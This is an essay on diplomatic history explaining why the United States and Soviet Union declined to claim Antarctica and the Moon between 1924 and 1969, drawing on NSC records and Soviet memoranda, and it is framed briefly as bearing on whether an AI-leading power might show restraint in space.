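# Why leading powers declined to claim Antarctica and the Moon, and whether a leader in AI might hold back in space

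## What does it mean to claim new territory, or to hold back?

When the United States and the Soviet Union became the world's strongest powers after the Second World War, no state had a settled title to Antarctica or the Moon. Earlier great powers had often annexed such land when they could, but these two did not. In Antarctica they ran the largest expeditions, refused to accept anyone else's claims and made none of their own. In 1967, two years before American astronauts landed on the Moon, they signed a treaty that bars any nation from owning any part of it. Their reasons bear on whether a country or company with a large lead in AI would hold back in the same way if it could take the energy, materials and sites of space before anyone else.

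Antarctica is the stranger case of restraint, because weaker states had already claimed territory there. The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (February 1958) ranked Soviet activity on the continent second only to American. The Soviet Union had five bases and was building a sixth. The United States had seven, all part of the International Geophysical Year (IGY), the scientific programme of July 1957 to December 1958 under which twelve countries ran Antarctic stations. Britain had sixteen stations, but they were small. Even in early 1962, eight British bases housed 90 men, while two American ones housed 184. Yet Britain, New Zealand, Australia, Norway, France, Argentina and Chile had together claimed 300 of the 360 degrees of longitude around the South Pole.

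### Claiming, occupying, refusing, reserving

A territorial claim is a state's formal declaration that an area is under its sovereignty. Britain made the first large claim in Antarctica on 21 July 1908, in letters patent (a decree of the Crown) covering Graham Land and several island groups between 20° and 80° west. The claim was so carelessly drafted that, read literally, it included part of the South American mainland, as Wilson notes in *National Interests and Claims in the Antarctic*. Britain issued a correction in 1917.

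Only a government can make such a claim. The American aviator Lincoln Ellsworth claimed some 350,000 square miles of Antarctica for the United States, and in 1936 Congress awarded him a gold medal for it. But the US government took no steps to adopt the claim, as *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) recounts, so it could endorse or disavow Ellsworth's act later.

To establish a claim to land that no state owns, a state must declare the claim and show effective occupation, meaning settlement or the continuous exercise of authority. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes set a very strict standard for occupation in 1924. In a letter to an American citizen that May, he wrote that discovery, even with a formal ceremony of possession, gives no valid title "unless the discovery is followed by an actual settlement". A month earlier he had told Norway that the polar climate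 made settlement impossible. By that standard, no state, including the United States, could own any part of Antarctica.

Nine years later, an international court required much less. In *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland* (1933), the Permanent Court of International Justice had to decide whether Norway could occupy a stretch of Greenland's east coast that Denmark regarded as its own. The court required Denmark to show "the intention and will to act as sovereign" and some actual display of authority. It added that earlier tribunals had often accepted very little display of authority in thinly populated land, so long as no rival had a better case. Denmark won largely on paperwork, having passed laws for the whole island, signed treaties that made an exception for Greenland, and in 1863 granted an Englishman a trading concession on a coast where it had no colony of its own.

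The judgment does not fully apply to Antarctica, because Greenland had inhabitants and no power had disputed Danish sovereignty there before 1921. But it suggests why the Antarctic claimants took post offices and licences so seriously. Argentina has staffed a weather station on Laurie Island, in the South Orkneys, since 1904, and bases its claim mainly on that presence. Chile keeps a maritime governor and a postal official at one of its bases. In January 1934 the British ambassador in Washington complained that an American expedition had opened a post office on the coast claimed for New Zealand, and had not applied for a wireless licence or permission to fly.

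Non-recognition is the refusal to accept other states' claims as valid. A government has to put it on record, because a rival can treat silence as consent. When Britain sent Argentina its 1908 claim, Argentina sent back a routine acknowledgement without comment. The British minister in Buenos Aires took this as acceptance, and Britain still cited the reply against Argentina in its 1955 application to the International Court of Justice. The United States was more careful to state its position. In January 1939, for instance, its ambassador in Paris told the French government that the United States could not accept that discovery alone gives a state sovereignty.

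A state has reserved rights when it announces that it makes no claim now but keeps whatever grounds it has for making one later. Those grounds, called its basis of claim, are the discoveries, expeditions or stations on which it could rest a future claim. Muntean dates the first express American reservation to February 1934, in the reply to the British complaint about the post office. Britain raised the matter again that December. In *The Secretary of State to the British Ambassador (Lindsay)*, Secretary of State Cordell Hull saw no useful purpose in discussing it and repeated the reservation. The United States never specified which rights it meant, but it was privately adding to them. In November 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt authorised an expedition under the polar explorer Richard Byrd to drop written claims from aircraft and leave them in cairns.

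There is some tension in the American position. If discovery without settlement gives no title, American discoveries had given the United States few rights to reserve. The reservation makes more sense as a precaution, in case other states came to accept a weaker test for title than Hughes's.

The Soviet position was vaguer still. In *The Soviet Memorandum on the Antarctic, 1950* (1950), sent to the United States and six of the claimants, the Soviet Government refused to recognise as legal any decision on the continent's regime taken without its participation. It cited the voyage of the Russian naval officers Bellingshausen and Lazarev, whom it credited with first reaching Antarctica in the early nineteenth century. The CIA analysts counted this as a reservation of rights, though the memorandum contains no express reservation and names no territory. The Soviet Government asked only to take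 part in the settlement. In practice the difference was small, since a government that has a say in the settlement can raise a claim there.

### The map in 1958

The claims were sectors, wedges that narrow towards the Pole between two lines of longitude. From the South Atlantic eastward, they were as follows.

| Claimant | Sector | Year of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 20° W to 45° E | 1939 |
| Australia | 45° E to 160° E, except the French sector | 1933 |
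| France | 136° E to 142° E | 1924 |
| New Zealand | 160° E to 150° W | 1923 |
| None (the unclaimed sector) | 150° W to 90° W | |
| Chile | 90° W to 53° W | 1940 |
| Britain | 80° W to 20° W | 1908 |
| Argentina | 74° W to 25° W | 1942 |

The claims in the last three rows, those of Britain, Argentina and Chile, conflicted. All three countries claimed the area between 53° and 74° west, which includes most of the Antarctic Peninsula, the mildest part of the continent and the easiest to reach. Argentina and Chile agreed in 1941 that they alone had rights there, but they never settled a boundary. In 1947 an Argentine party went to Deception Island to protest against a British base and built its own base four miles away. Wilson, who handled Antarctic affairs at the State Department in 1957 and 1958, mentions shots in the air and stolen flags, but also friendly football matches. From 1949 the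 three governments exchanged notes every year saying that they saw no need to send warships south of 60°S.

The unclaimed sector, between 90° and 150° west, is mostly Marie Byrd Land, a high and largely inaccessible ice plateau. A State Department draft also listed the area inland of Norway's claim as unclaimed. Boggs (1957) sent this draft to officials of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's council on security policy, in *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat*.

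The Soviet stations were all in the Australian sector, while the Americans had stations in the New Zealand and Australian sectors and the area that Britain and Argentina disputed, plus one in the unclaimed sector and one at the Pole, where the sectors meet. According to Wilson, all the claimants openly wished that the United States would claim the unclaimed sector.

### Four things a power can do

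A power with ownerless land in reach has four courses open to it:

- It can assert a claim, and then has to maintain it against states that refuse to recognise it.
- It can reserve its rights. This costs a diplomatic note and commits it to nothing.
- It can renounce, giving up its grounds for a claim whatever anyone else does. The land stays open to the next comer.
- It can agree with others that nobody may claim. It loses its own chance, and in exchange its rivals lose theirs.

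A power that has reserved its right to claim territory can still claim it later, unlike one that has renounced that right, though a map shows no claim by either. A government that has only reserved its rights may be waiting for a better moment, so the lack of a claim is poor evidence of restraint.

In Antarctica, both powers reserved the right to make claims later. The United States did so while refusing to recognize other countries' claims, and the Soviet Union took much the same position in looser language. In May 1958, President Eisenhower announced in his *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica* that the United States had invited eleven other countries, including the Soviet Union, to confer on keeping the continent peaceful. The Antarctic Treaty that followed in 1959 went only part of the way toward an agreement that nobody may claim territory. Article IV bars new claims while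 the treaty is in force but leaves old claims and reserved rights unchanged.

The leading powers ruled out claims to the Moon entirely. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 establishes non-appropriation, the rule that no nation may make the Moon or any other part of space its own. Unlike the Antarctic Treaty, it has no clause protecting older rights.

### Timeline, 1924 to 1969

| Date | Event |
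|---|---|
| April–May 1924 | Hughes states that discovery without settlement gives no title to polar land |
| February 1934 | The United States expressly reserves its Antarctic rights for the first time |
| January 1939 | Norway claims its sector; the Soviet Union protests to Norway over the annexation of Peter I Island |
| November 1939 | Roosevelt authorises Byrd's expedition to leave written claims |
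| 1948 | The United States proposes an international regime to the seven claimants; most refuse |
| June 1950 | The Soviet Union demands a part in any Antarctic settlement |
| May 1957 | A State Department draft proposes a US claim, with a target date of 1 January 1959 |
| July 1957 – December 1958 | International Geophysical Year |
| May 1958 | The United States invites eleven countries to negotiate a treaty |
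| September 1959 | The Soviet probe Luna 2 strikes the Moon |
| 1 December 1959 | Twelve countries sign the Antarctic Treaty |
| 23 June 1961 | The Antarctic Treaty enters into force |
| January 1967 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Outer Space Treaty |
| October 1967 | The Outer Space Treaty enters into force |
| July 1969 | Apollo 11 lands; its crew plant a US flag, and Washington makes no claim |

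### What "within reach" meant

Holding territory in the ordinary sense requires the ability to reach a place, stay there, and keep others out. A power may have some of these abilities without the rest, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had all three in Antarctica or on the Moon.

In Antarctica both powers could visit and, at some expense, stay. Byrd's expedition of 1939 set up two bases that Washington meant to be permanent, but closed them in 1941 as the war spread. By 1957 staying was routine, though still uncertain enough that the State Department draft Boggs forwarded called for two years' supplies at every station, so that one failed relief voyage would not end the work. Keeping others out was harder. Australia had no means of removing the Soviet stations from its sector. The State Department doubted that an American claim would make the Soviets leave, and in a companion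 paper it noted that any boundary on the ice would be difficult to police.

The Moon was harder to reach and occupy than Antarctica. The Apollo 11 crew spent less than a day on the surface. The longest later Apollo stay lasted about three days, and the landings stopped in 1972. The Soviet Union landed probes but never a person. So in the 1960s the two governments were giving up claims to a place that neither could occupy and only the United States could visit, briefly and with difficulty.

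That means a state gives up less by holding back, and so deserves less credit for it. But the difficulty of holding the land cannot by itself explain why the United States made no claim in Antarctica. Seven smaller states had made claims there without being able to keep others out, in some cases based on a few huts and a postal service, and the Greenland judges had accepted limited evidence where no rival had a better case. The United States had no rival claimant in the unclaimed sector. The CIA analysts thought the Soviet Union did not yet have any historical basis for a claim there, while the United States had decades of exploration and a working station. The United States could have had a claim at least as good as most of the existing ones.

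## Why did the United States plan an Antarctic claim and then not make it?

American officials knew they had good grounds for a claim, and they had been adding to them for about twenty years. In June 1957 the NSC adopted a plan to announce a claim after the IGY ended. Nine months later it adopted a different plan, for an international regime with no American claim. By then it had postponed the claim three times, for different reasons each time.

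### Explorers and claim papers, 1924 to 1955

Hughes stated his 1924 rule, that discovery without settlement gives no title, in reply to two letters. Norway's minister in Washington, Helmer Bryn, had written that Norway would take possession of any land the explorer Roald Amundsen found on his upcoming Arctic expedition. An American, Anson Prescott, had asked whether the United States claimed the Antarctic coast that the naval officer Charles Wilkes had explored in 1840. Hughes therefore applied the same test to Norwegian and American discoveries, a consistency that Muntean considers unusual in governments.

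For some years the United States followed the rule. Before Byrd's flight to the South Pole in 1929, the State Department had its consul general in Wellington tell New Zealand that the expedition was purely scientific and had no official backing. President Hoover congratulated Byrd after the flight but did not claim any territory. When Byrd was preparing to go south again in 1933, President Roosevelt asked him to mail a letter from his base for the president's stamp collection.

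In *History of United States Policy in Antarctica*, a State Department lecture, Reynolds (1963) traced all later policy to Hughes's position, which was to recognise no claims, make none for the moment and reserve all rights. But by the late 1930s the government was acting as if discovery might count towards a claim after all. In 1938 Secretary of State Hull advised Ellsworth, who was about to leave on another expedition, to claim for the United States any new territory he explored, photographed or mapped, even inside another country's sector. Ellsworth was to do this as a private citizen, and Hull would not put the advice in writing.

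The following January the State Department gave Roosevelt five reasons to consider claims in both polar regions. Aviation across the Arctic was developing, there were reports of minerals and fuel in Antarctica, and the Army and Navy had a strategic interest. Other governments were strengthening their own claims, and the German and Japanese embassies had shown interest in press stories about American claims. Ten months later Roosevelt ordered Byrd to leave written claims on the ice, which did not commit the government to anything.

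After the war the Navy sent Operation Highjump, the largest Antarctic expedition yet. Its stated purposes were to train men and test equipment in the cold, and to consolidate and extend American sovereignty. The next season a smaller naval expedition, Operation Windmill, used helicopters to fix positions on the ground so that mapmakers could use Highjump's aerial photographs.

In September 1955 the Operations Coordinating Board (1955), which oversaw how NSC policy was carried out, considered a memorandum from its executive officer, Elmer Staats. Staats reported that hardly any of the photographs from the late 1940s had been used to make maps with American place names. The board urged the Defense Department to find up to $200,000 to start the work. Maps and place names are among the cheapest evidence a claimant can produce, so a government set on making a claim would probably not have left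 them undone for eight years.

### The failed plan for joint rule, 1948

In 1948 the Truman administration tried to settle all the Antarctic claims together. Britain, Argentina and Chile, all friendly with the United States, were quarrelling over the Antarctic Peninsula. The State Department first asked the claimants about a United Nations trusteeship, in which one or more states run a territory under UN supervision. When that failed, it sent them a draft agreement for a condominium, or joint rule by the United States and the seven claimants.

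This plan also included an American claim. The United States would first claim the areas where it had grounds, to put itself on an equal footing with the other seven claimants, and all eight would then merge their claims into one. In a paper that Boggs circulated in 1957, the State Department noted as an advantage that Washington would not have to decide beforehand how much land it wanted. All seven claimants except Britain and New Zealand turned the plan down at once.

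Julio Escudero, a Chilean, proposed a more modest plan in which the claimants would keep their claims but refrain from enforcing them. *Tethered to an iceberg* (Moore, 1999) argues that American officials could not agree on whether Antarctica mattered to national security, and that their effort to win prestige as peacemakers complicated the dispute so much that they had to fall back on the Chilean plan. A standstill among friendly countries created a new problem, because it gave the Americans no easy way to keep the Soviet Union out. In June 1950 the Soviet Union demanded a part in any settlement, which made excluding it harder, and the dispute was still unsettled when Truman left office.

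### Eisenhower puts it off twice

Under Eisenhower the question came before the NSC again and again. Four meetings decided it:

| Meeting | Proposal before the council | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 1954 | Announce a claim soon, then negotiate over the overlaps | The United States goes on reserving its rights |
| January 1956 | Claim the unclaimed sector, perhaps with other areas | The United States goes on reserving its rights |
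| June 1957 | Announce a claim once the IGY is over | The council adopts the plan |
| March 1958 | Propose an international regime, without a claim | The council adopts the plan |

The council's Planning Board, the officials who drafted its papers, made the first proposal in NSC 5424. Nearly all the board's members wanted an early claim, and the CIA's member differed only in wanting a smaller one. Dobransky (2014), in *The Eisenhower Administration's Formulation of U.S. Antarctic Policy, 1953-1959*, follows the debate through the declassified papers. Eisenhower spoke first at the July meeting and said he wanted to go slowly. He thought an announcement was premature and likely to create more problems than it solved, and that American activity was enough to keep an informal claim alive. Only Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, then argued for a claim. He did not get one, but he did get the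 policy to explicitly exclude the Soviet Union from any negotiation.

Nobody at the meeting opposed a claim in principle. In the approved policy, NSC 5424/1, the council judged that Antarctica had "little or no present economic value" but that new knowledge or technology might greatly raise its importance. This is an argument from option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known.

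In April 1955 the State and Defense Departments disagreed about when to make the claim. State wanted to claim first and then settle the overlaps with friendly countries one by one. Defense asked for a year to find out which parts of the continent had military or economic value. State's officials conceded in May that nothing was urgent. They also foresaw that one year would become three or four, because almost everyone in the government wanted to avoid disrupting the International Geophysical Year (IGY).

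That autumn the Soviet Union announced an expedition of its own. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, told the council on 8 September that once the Soviets had set foot on the continent they would never leave, and he urged a claim before they arrived. Herbert Hoover Jr., the under secretary of state, replied that a claim might add to the confusion because so many friendly governments already claimed land there. The council asked the Planning Board for a review.

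The board answered in December with NSC 5528, which set out three options. The United States could continue to reserve its rights, claim the unclaimed sector, or claim that sector and every other area where its activity gave it grounds to. The board thought either claim would counter the Soviets better than no claim, and it slightly preferred the smaller one. If the United States claimed land inside other countries' sectors because it had been active there, it would find it hard to object when the Soviet Union did the same.

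The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, preferred to claim nothing for the time being. They feared that claiming only the unclaimed sector could look like consent to the seven existing claims and hamper anything the United States might want to do later. A wider claim could bring disputes over areas "of little or no value".

According to the National Security Council's record of its meeting on 12 January 1956, Eisenhower interrupted the briefing to ask Alan Waterman, head of the National Science Foundation, what the United States could hope to get for the expense of backing up claims in Antarctica. Waterman replied that weather data would be very valuable but that very little was known about resources. Eisenhower doubted that minerals would be worth the cost of digging them out. An aide pointed out that the paper under discussion did compare claiming territory with reserving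 the right to claim it. Eisenhower accepted this, but said that before buying a horse he would want to know "what he was going to do with him besides feed him".

Admiral Donald Duncan, the vice chief of naval operations, explained that working toward a claim was so expensive because no one knew precisely what the United States would have to do to establish one, so the Navy could not tell when it had done enough. International law required effective occupation but did not specify how much, and a careful claimant could go on exploring and building for years. Eisenhower decided to stop paying for the claim. He limited reconnaissance to what the scientists needed, and the council rewrote the policy to support a programme "for scientific purposes only". He reserved all American rights and asked the secretary of state to sound out friendly countries about a condominium, or joint sovereignty.

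### A claim for 1959

Australia reopened the matter in March 1957 with a public campaign for an American claim. The State Department agreed with the Australians and warned that delay would invite others to acquire "squatters' rights". After a conference in Australia that month, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, the CIA director's brother, asked for another review. In April the Defense Department also came to favor a claim. Mansfield Sprague, an assistant secretary, wrote that a claim was now timely and should be larger than the one State had in mind.

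Both departments now wanted a claim, but at a Planning Board meeting in late April, the Interior Department and the National Science Foundation argued against making one at that time. CIA officials had already warned that the Soviet reaction would outweigh whatever the United States gained by "pleasing the Australians". Robert Cutler, who chaired the board as Eisenhower's national security assistant, gathered the objections in an interim report. The government did not know which parts of the continent were worth having, and a claim might end Soviet cooperation in the IGY or provoke a Soviet claim. Cutler also wrote that a claim would not keep the Soviets away, since only force could do that.

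The State Department continued to plan a claim. In the draft policy that Boggs forwarded in May, its officials wrote that the immediate question was "not whether to assert a claim but when", and proposed 1 January 1959, the day after the IGY ended. Under the draft, the United States would publish its claims at once if the Soviet Union claimed first or the United Nations looked likely to act. In the meantime, it would start talks with the seven claimants.

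The draft left open what kind of claim this would be. The simplest version was to claim the unclaimed areas, reserve rights elsewhere, and recognise the seven other claims in whole or in part. Eight friendly states would then have claimed the full circle around the Pole. The United States could also offer to share disputed areas with individual rivals, merge all the claims into a condominium, or put the continent under a UN trusteeship. The officials thought that any form of claim might prompt the Soviet Union to make one too. They valued a claim mainly because it would strengthen the United States' legal position in opposing Soviet claims later.

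At its meeting of 26 June, the council talked mostly about money. According to the National Security Council's record (1957), Secretary Dulles saw no need to spend more on Antarctic science than the government wanted to, because the United States already had "a sufficiently good basis" for its claims. Eisenhower thought the United States would probably need no permanent stations after 1958. Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson complained about the expense, and Percival Brundage, the budget director, thought it was a very bad time to stake claims. Cutler answered by quoting the paragraph on timing, which said that the United States would announce nothing until the IGY was no longer a major consideration, and then, after another review, would announce its whole claim.

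The council adopted this as NSC 5715/1 and restricted the paper to those with a strict need to know. It was the closest the United States came to making a claim, but it was still not very close, because the government had not yet worked out which areas to claim and would review the matter again before saying anything. The council also agreed to consider closing stations after the IGY and sending occasional expeditions instead. That would have reduced the American presence just as the claim came to depend on it under the test of effective occupation.

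### The plan gives way, January to March 1958

In October 1957 American diplomats began secret talks with Britain, Australia and New Zealand about a claim and an international regime. Congress also took some interest. The Christchurch newspaper report *U.S. Urged To Stake Claims In Antarctic* (Press, 1957) described a leading Republican who wanted a nuclear-powered icebreaker, costing perhaps $40 million, partly because of the situation in Antarctica.

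The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records a meeting on 10 January 1958 at which Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, worried about the money his service was spending at McMurdo, in the sector New Zealand claimed. The United States, he feared, might be "building a house on someone else's lot". He suggested that the United States join Australia and New Zealand in asserting sovereignty over all the areas they claimed. Robert Murphy, the deputy under secretary of state, admitted that if the Soviet Union announced a claim then, the United States would be undecided about which areas it should or could claim. In May 1957, his department had wanted the United States to be ready to publish its claims immediately if that happened.

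Two weeks later the Chiefs had changed their position, as Murphy pointed out to them. General Nathan Twining, their chairman, now wanted the country to be ready to assert claims because the Soviets might do so first. Burke wanted to claim every area where the United States had any legitimate ground, even if it did not press all the claims. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958), Paul Daniels, the department's special adviser on Antarctica, replied that a very broad claim would cause more trouble with friendly countries than it was worth. He said a claim during the IGY would bring politics into the science and might bring Antarctica before the UN General Assembly. He also argued that the Soviets would probably keep their bases anyway, and that the United States could watch their activity inside an international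 regime, whereas they would probably redouble their efforts outside one.

Daniels also had a way to limit the risk, which was to invite the interested governments to negotiate a regime and reaffirm all US rights in the same announcement. If the negotiation failed, the United States would still have restated its position and would get credit for trying. According to Dobransky, Daniels had told Secretary Dulles in mid-January that the British, Australians and New Zealanders also thought a regime without territorial claims was possible in the near future. The administration had not had such an alternative in 1957. In February the alternative gained support from the intelligence agencies' estimate that the Soviet Union would probably come to a conference if the United States had not claimed territory first.

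When the council met on 6 March, the Chiefs wanted to claim the unclaimed sector as soon as possible, along with areas in other countries' sectors, and to give the Soviet Union no voice in running the continent. According to the National Security Council's record of the meeting (1958), Secretary Dulles said he naturally sympathized with both demands and had shared them when the rewriting of the policy began. He had since come to think it impracticable to shut the Soviets out, because most of the other countries would not support the attempt and he saw no way to remove the Soviets from Antarctica without force. He thought a wide American claim would "at once precipitate conflicting claims" and would probably bring the United States little closer to what it wanted.

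Dulles now said that the United States wanted a continent without military bases. He was thinking of the next twenty years or more, and compared Antarctica with Alaska, which nobody had thought of much advantage when the United States bought it. A claim could not keep Soviet bases out of the sector claimed by Australia, but an agreement to demilitarise the whole continent might. Dulles still worried about the Soviet threat, but he no longer believed that a claim would do anything about it.

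Burke objected that the United States had had bad experiences negotiating with the Russians. He feared that they would use the proposal as propaganda and perhaps suggest the same scheme for other parts of the world. He thought their claim was weak because Bellingshausen had sailed around Antarctica without landing. Eisenhower said Burke had not dealt with Dulles's point that if the Soviets set up a base and stayed, only force could remove them. According to the note-taker, Burke replied that he doubted whether bases in the Antarctic were practicable, although Dobransky writes that he had no response. This reply did little to help the Chiefs' case, because if bases were impracticable, there was less reason to keep the Soviets out.

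Donald Quarles, the acting secretary of defense, did not side with the Chiefs. He said everyone would like to exclude the Soviet Union but agreed that it could not be done. He also doubted that Moscow would accept the terms, so the Chiefs might have little to fear. Quarles did want the United States to have its claims drawn up and ready to proclaim, and he understood everyone to agree. The council adopted the new policy, which became NSC 5804/1, with a footnote that allowed the government to leave parts of Antarctica out of the joint administration. Dulles expected to need the footnote for the Peninsula, where Argentina and Chile were at odds with Britain.

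### How much each reason counts for

Cost mattered most in 1956, when Eisenhower asked about the expense of substantiating a claim and got no good answer. But it cannot explain the decision of March 1958. By June 1957 Dulles believed that the United States had already paid for an adequate basis of claim, so announcing one need not have cost much more. Quarles also warned that the regime that replaced the claim, an agreement with the Soviets, would be expensive to enforce and that the United States would pay most of the bill. Dulles replied that any such expense was perhaps 25 years away, and the council went ahead.

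The scientists had more influence over the timing. From 1955 on, hardly anyone in the government wanted to claim land during the IGY, and Waterman was still firmly against it in January 1958. But this was a reason to wait only until the end of 1958, the date the State Department had picked for the claim. The scientists kept the question open long enough for the alternative to appear.

Allies disagreed about an American claim. Australia, New Zealand and Britain wanted the United States to take the unclaimed sector, and would not have minded a formal statement of wider claims. Argentina and Chile were likely to resist any arrangement that touched their sectors. Concern for allies was therefore a reason not to make the wide claim that the Chiefs wanted, but hardly a reason not to claim the unclaimed sector alone. The better objection to that narrow claim was the one the Chiefs had made in 1956,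 that it might seem to concede the rest of the continent to others.

That objection came from past policy. Washington had refused for decades to recognise any claim in Antarctica, and it held that as a non-claimant it needed nobody's permission to build at McMurdo or at the Pole. The State Department's simplest plan for 1959 would have recognised seven other countries' claims in order to gain one for the United States, which could then no longer have insisted on going wherever it liked on the continent. Past policy was therefore a reason not to claim, but nobody at the meetings of 1956, 1957 and 1958 seems to have treated Hughes's rule as binding. His name does not appear in the released records of any of the three.

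The Soviet presence is the hardest cause to weigh because it was the main argument for claiming quickly in 1955 and the main argument against claiming in 1958. By then the Soviets were building in Antarctica, and the Americans had come to accept that they would stay. Muntean also suggests that the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 influenced the new policy, which referred to "recent technological advances". Cutler had already made the argument about force in April 1957, but the council adopted a claim anyway two months later. The argument seems to have become decisive only once Daniels could offer an alternative. Of all the causes, the Soviet presence best fits the timing of Dulles's change of mind and his own account of it.

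American restraint was also conditional. Under the 1957 draft, the United States would have made a claim at once if the Soviet Union did. A Soviet claim that year would probably have led to an American one, even if Washington had not settled the boundaries.

### Paralysis or policy?

Moore (2001), in *A 'sort' of self-denial*, blames indecision for what the United States gave up in Antarctica. He argues that American officials were trapped by having repeated for so long that they made no claims and recognised none, while the rights earned by their huge expeditions gradually weakened. Many of them thought a formal claim more important than scientific cooperation. In the end they chose "to formalize their policy-making paralysis" by proposing a treaty that froze everyone's position, much as Escudero had suggested ten years before.

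Muntean presents this history as a success. In his account, Hughes laid down the principle in 1924, Eisenhower reaffirmed it in 1958, and every president since has kept to it because it served the national interest. For two decades in between, the government quietly took steps toward a claim. Muntean calls this a "dalliance", but stresses that the government never disavowed Hughes during that time, either publicly or internally.

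Much in the records supports Moore's account. The departments changed sides more than once. State wanted a claim in 1955 and 1957 but argued against one in 1958, while the Chiefs opposed claiming in January 1956 and demanded a large claim two years later. Duncan could not say what a claim required, and Murphy could not say where one would be. In March 1958 Dulles told the council that talks with other countries had so far been tentative because the United States "lacked a fixed U.S. position". Moore's account also fits the fact that the maps were not made.

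Most of the evidence for Muntean's view comes from American diplomatic notes and Eisenhower's decisions. In notes to Britain, France and Norway in the 1930s, the United States continued to refuse to recognise claims, and it never publicly took a different position. Eisenhower was more consistent than his advisers. He wanted to go slowly in 1954, asked for talks on joint rule in 1956 and chose an international regime in 1958. He did approve the 1957 plan, but it did not require him to act for eighteen months.

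The idea that the United States followed one policy for a century nonetheless oversimplifies what officials intended. Hull's advice to Ellsworth, the claim papers of 1939 and the sovereignty aims of Highjump make little sense if the government believed that discovery gave no title. The State Department's draft of May 1957, if carried out, would have ended non-recognition. The treaty's later success is good evidence that the decision not to claim was wise, but it doesn't show whether the officials who made that decision were following a principle.

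Moore's word, paralysis, fits the years from 1954 to 1957 better than the final choice. Rather than let NSC 5715/1 run on to its next review, the council considered a claim, heard the Joint Chiefs' case for it, and deliberately chose another course for reasons that Dulles gave in some detail. The decision was not especially high-minded. *Particular generalisation* (Moore, 2008) argues that American policy was strategic and less enlightened than people usually portray it, and that the United States at first opposed a ban on nuclear tests in Antarctica because it hoped to reserve the right to hold them. Sprague had told the Chiefs in January 1958 that the basic issue was to find the arrangement by which the United States would "come out best" against the Soviet Union.

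Dobransky offers a third reading, that the United States never dropped the claim. He writes that everyone at the March meeting agreed to prepare for a future claim, once the continent was better mapped, and he regards the international regime as another postponement. The State Department's telegram to its embassies on 15 February gives him some support, since it described the regime as temporary and kept the right to claim at any time. But Quarles spoke only of having claims ready "even though we made no claim", which is closer to a precaution than a plan. The government no longer had a date for a claim, or an event after which it meant to make one. Many senators still thought this was a mistake (Moore 2004, *Bungled publicity*), and 21 of them voted against the treaty in 1960, some because they did not trust the Soviets and some because the United States had gained no territory.

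## Why did the Soviet Union make no claim in Antarctica?

Shortly before the NSC chose a conference over a claim in March 1958, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would stay in Antarctica, make no claim there and probably attend the talks. The Soviet Union did all three. Its reasons are much harder to establish than the American ones, because no Soviet counterpart to the NSC's minutes has come to light. The evidence consists of a few public statements, the history of the expeditions, and files from the agencies that ran them.

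### Three statements, 1939 to 1950

The first Soviet statement concerned only Peter I Island, off western Antarctica, which Bellingshausen had discovered in January 1821. Toma (1956) notes in *Soviet Attitude Towards the Acquisition of Territorial Sovereignty in the Antarctic* that Norway declared the island its own in 1931. The Soviet Union protested only on 27 January 1939, two weeks after Norway had also claimed its large sector of the mainland. The Soviet Government told Norway that it did not recognise the claim to the island, according to the jurist Ovlashchenko in *Из истории формирования международно-правового режима Антарктики*, a Russian history of the continent's legal regime.

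For the next ten years Soviet officials seem to have paid little attention to who claimed what in Antarctica. In 1947 the General Staff published an atlas for officers that labelled parts of the continent "British possessions", "New Zealand possessions" and "Australian possessions". Ovlashchenko finds these labels hard to explain. Perhaps the mapmakers copied foreign maps, but a government that cared about not recognising these claims would probably have stopped them.

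The American plan of 1948, for joint rule by eight countries without the Soviet Union, changed this. On 10 February 1949 the Geographical Society of the USSR met in Leningrad to hear its president, Lev Berg, speak on Russian discoveries in the Antarctic. The members then voted unanimously that the states with a historical right to take part should settle the continent's future, and that no settlement without the Soviet Union could have legal force. They also asked the government to inform foreign states of Soviet rights and interests in Antarctica.

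Officially, then, the geographers prompted the diplomats. Lukin (2019), in *60 лет Договору об Антарктике*, an article for the Antarctic Treaty's sixtieth anniversary, writes that worried scientists passed a resolution that became the basis for the government's memorandum. Kirwan (1949), in *Russia and Antarctica*, written for a British weekly a few days after the meeting, doubted that the society had acted on its own. Soviet newspapers and radio had featured the resolution prominently, and Kirwan took it as a warning to other governments. Kirwan's reading seems more likely for the Soviet Union of 1949, though it rests on the publicity and not on any document. Kirwan also correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would challenge other countries' rights without claiming land itself.

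The memorandum followed on 7 June 1950. Besides the voyage of Bellingshausen and Lazarev, the Soviet Government cited Antarctica's importance for whaling and weather observation. Antarctic waters supplied nine-tenths of the world's whale catch, Soviet fleets hunted there every year, and weather observations from the far south were useful in the northern hemisphere. The Government also appealed to a general practice that all interested countries should help decide the future of any area of international importance. It offered to examine anyone's proposals on Antarctica's regime and the procedure for deciding it.

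None of these arguments would give a state title to land. A whaling fleet and an interest in the weather are reasons to have a say in how states run the region, but many other countries could give the same reasons. American officials saw the memorandum as largely a matter of prestige, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Future of Antarctica* (1950).

Soviet lawyers also rejected how the other countries had drawn their claims. S. V. Molodtsov, whose 1954 book Ovlashchenko quotes, wrote that states could not settle the continent's future by dividing it into sectors on their own authority. The Soviet Union had itself used sectors in the Arctic since a decree of 1926, but it held that the principle did not apply in the Antarctic. Molodtsov also distrusted the American alternative, and thought that talk of internationalising Antarctica was a cover for American domination.

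### How Bellingshausen became the discoverer of a continent

Only Bellingshausen's voyage of 1819–21 could have supported a claim to land, and Soviet writers were inconsistent about what he had discovered. Until the spring of 1949 they dated the discovery of the continent to January 1821, when he found what is now Alexander Island. Toma points out that on 31 March that year a historian at the Academy of Sciences gave the Soviet news agency TASS a new date, January 1820.

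The earlier date mattered because a Russian discovery in 1821 would have come after two rival sightings. The British naval officer Edward Bransfield saw the northern end of the Antarctic Peninsula on 30 January 1820, and the American sealer Nathaniel Palmer saw part of it that November.

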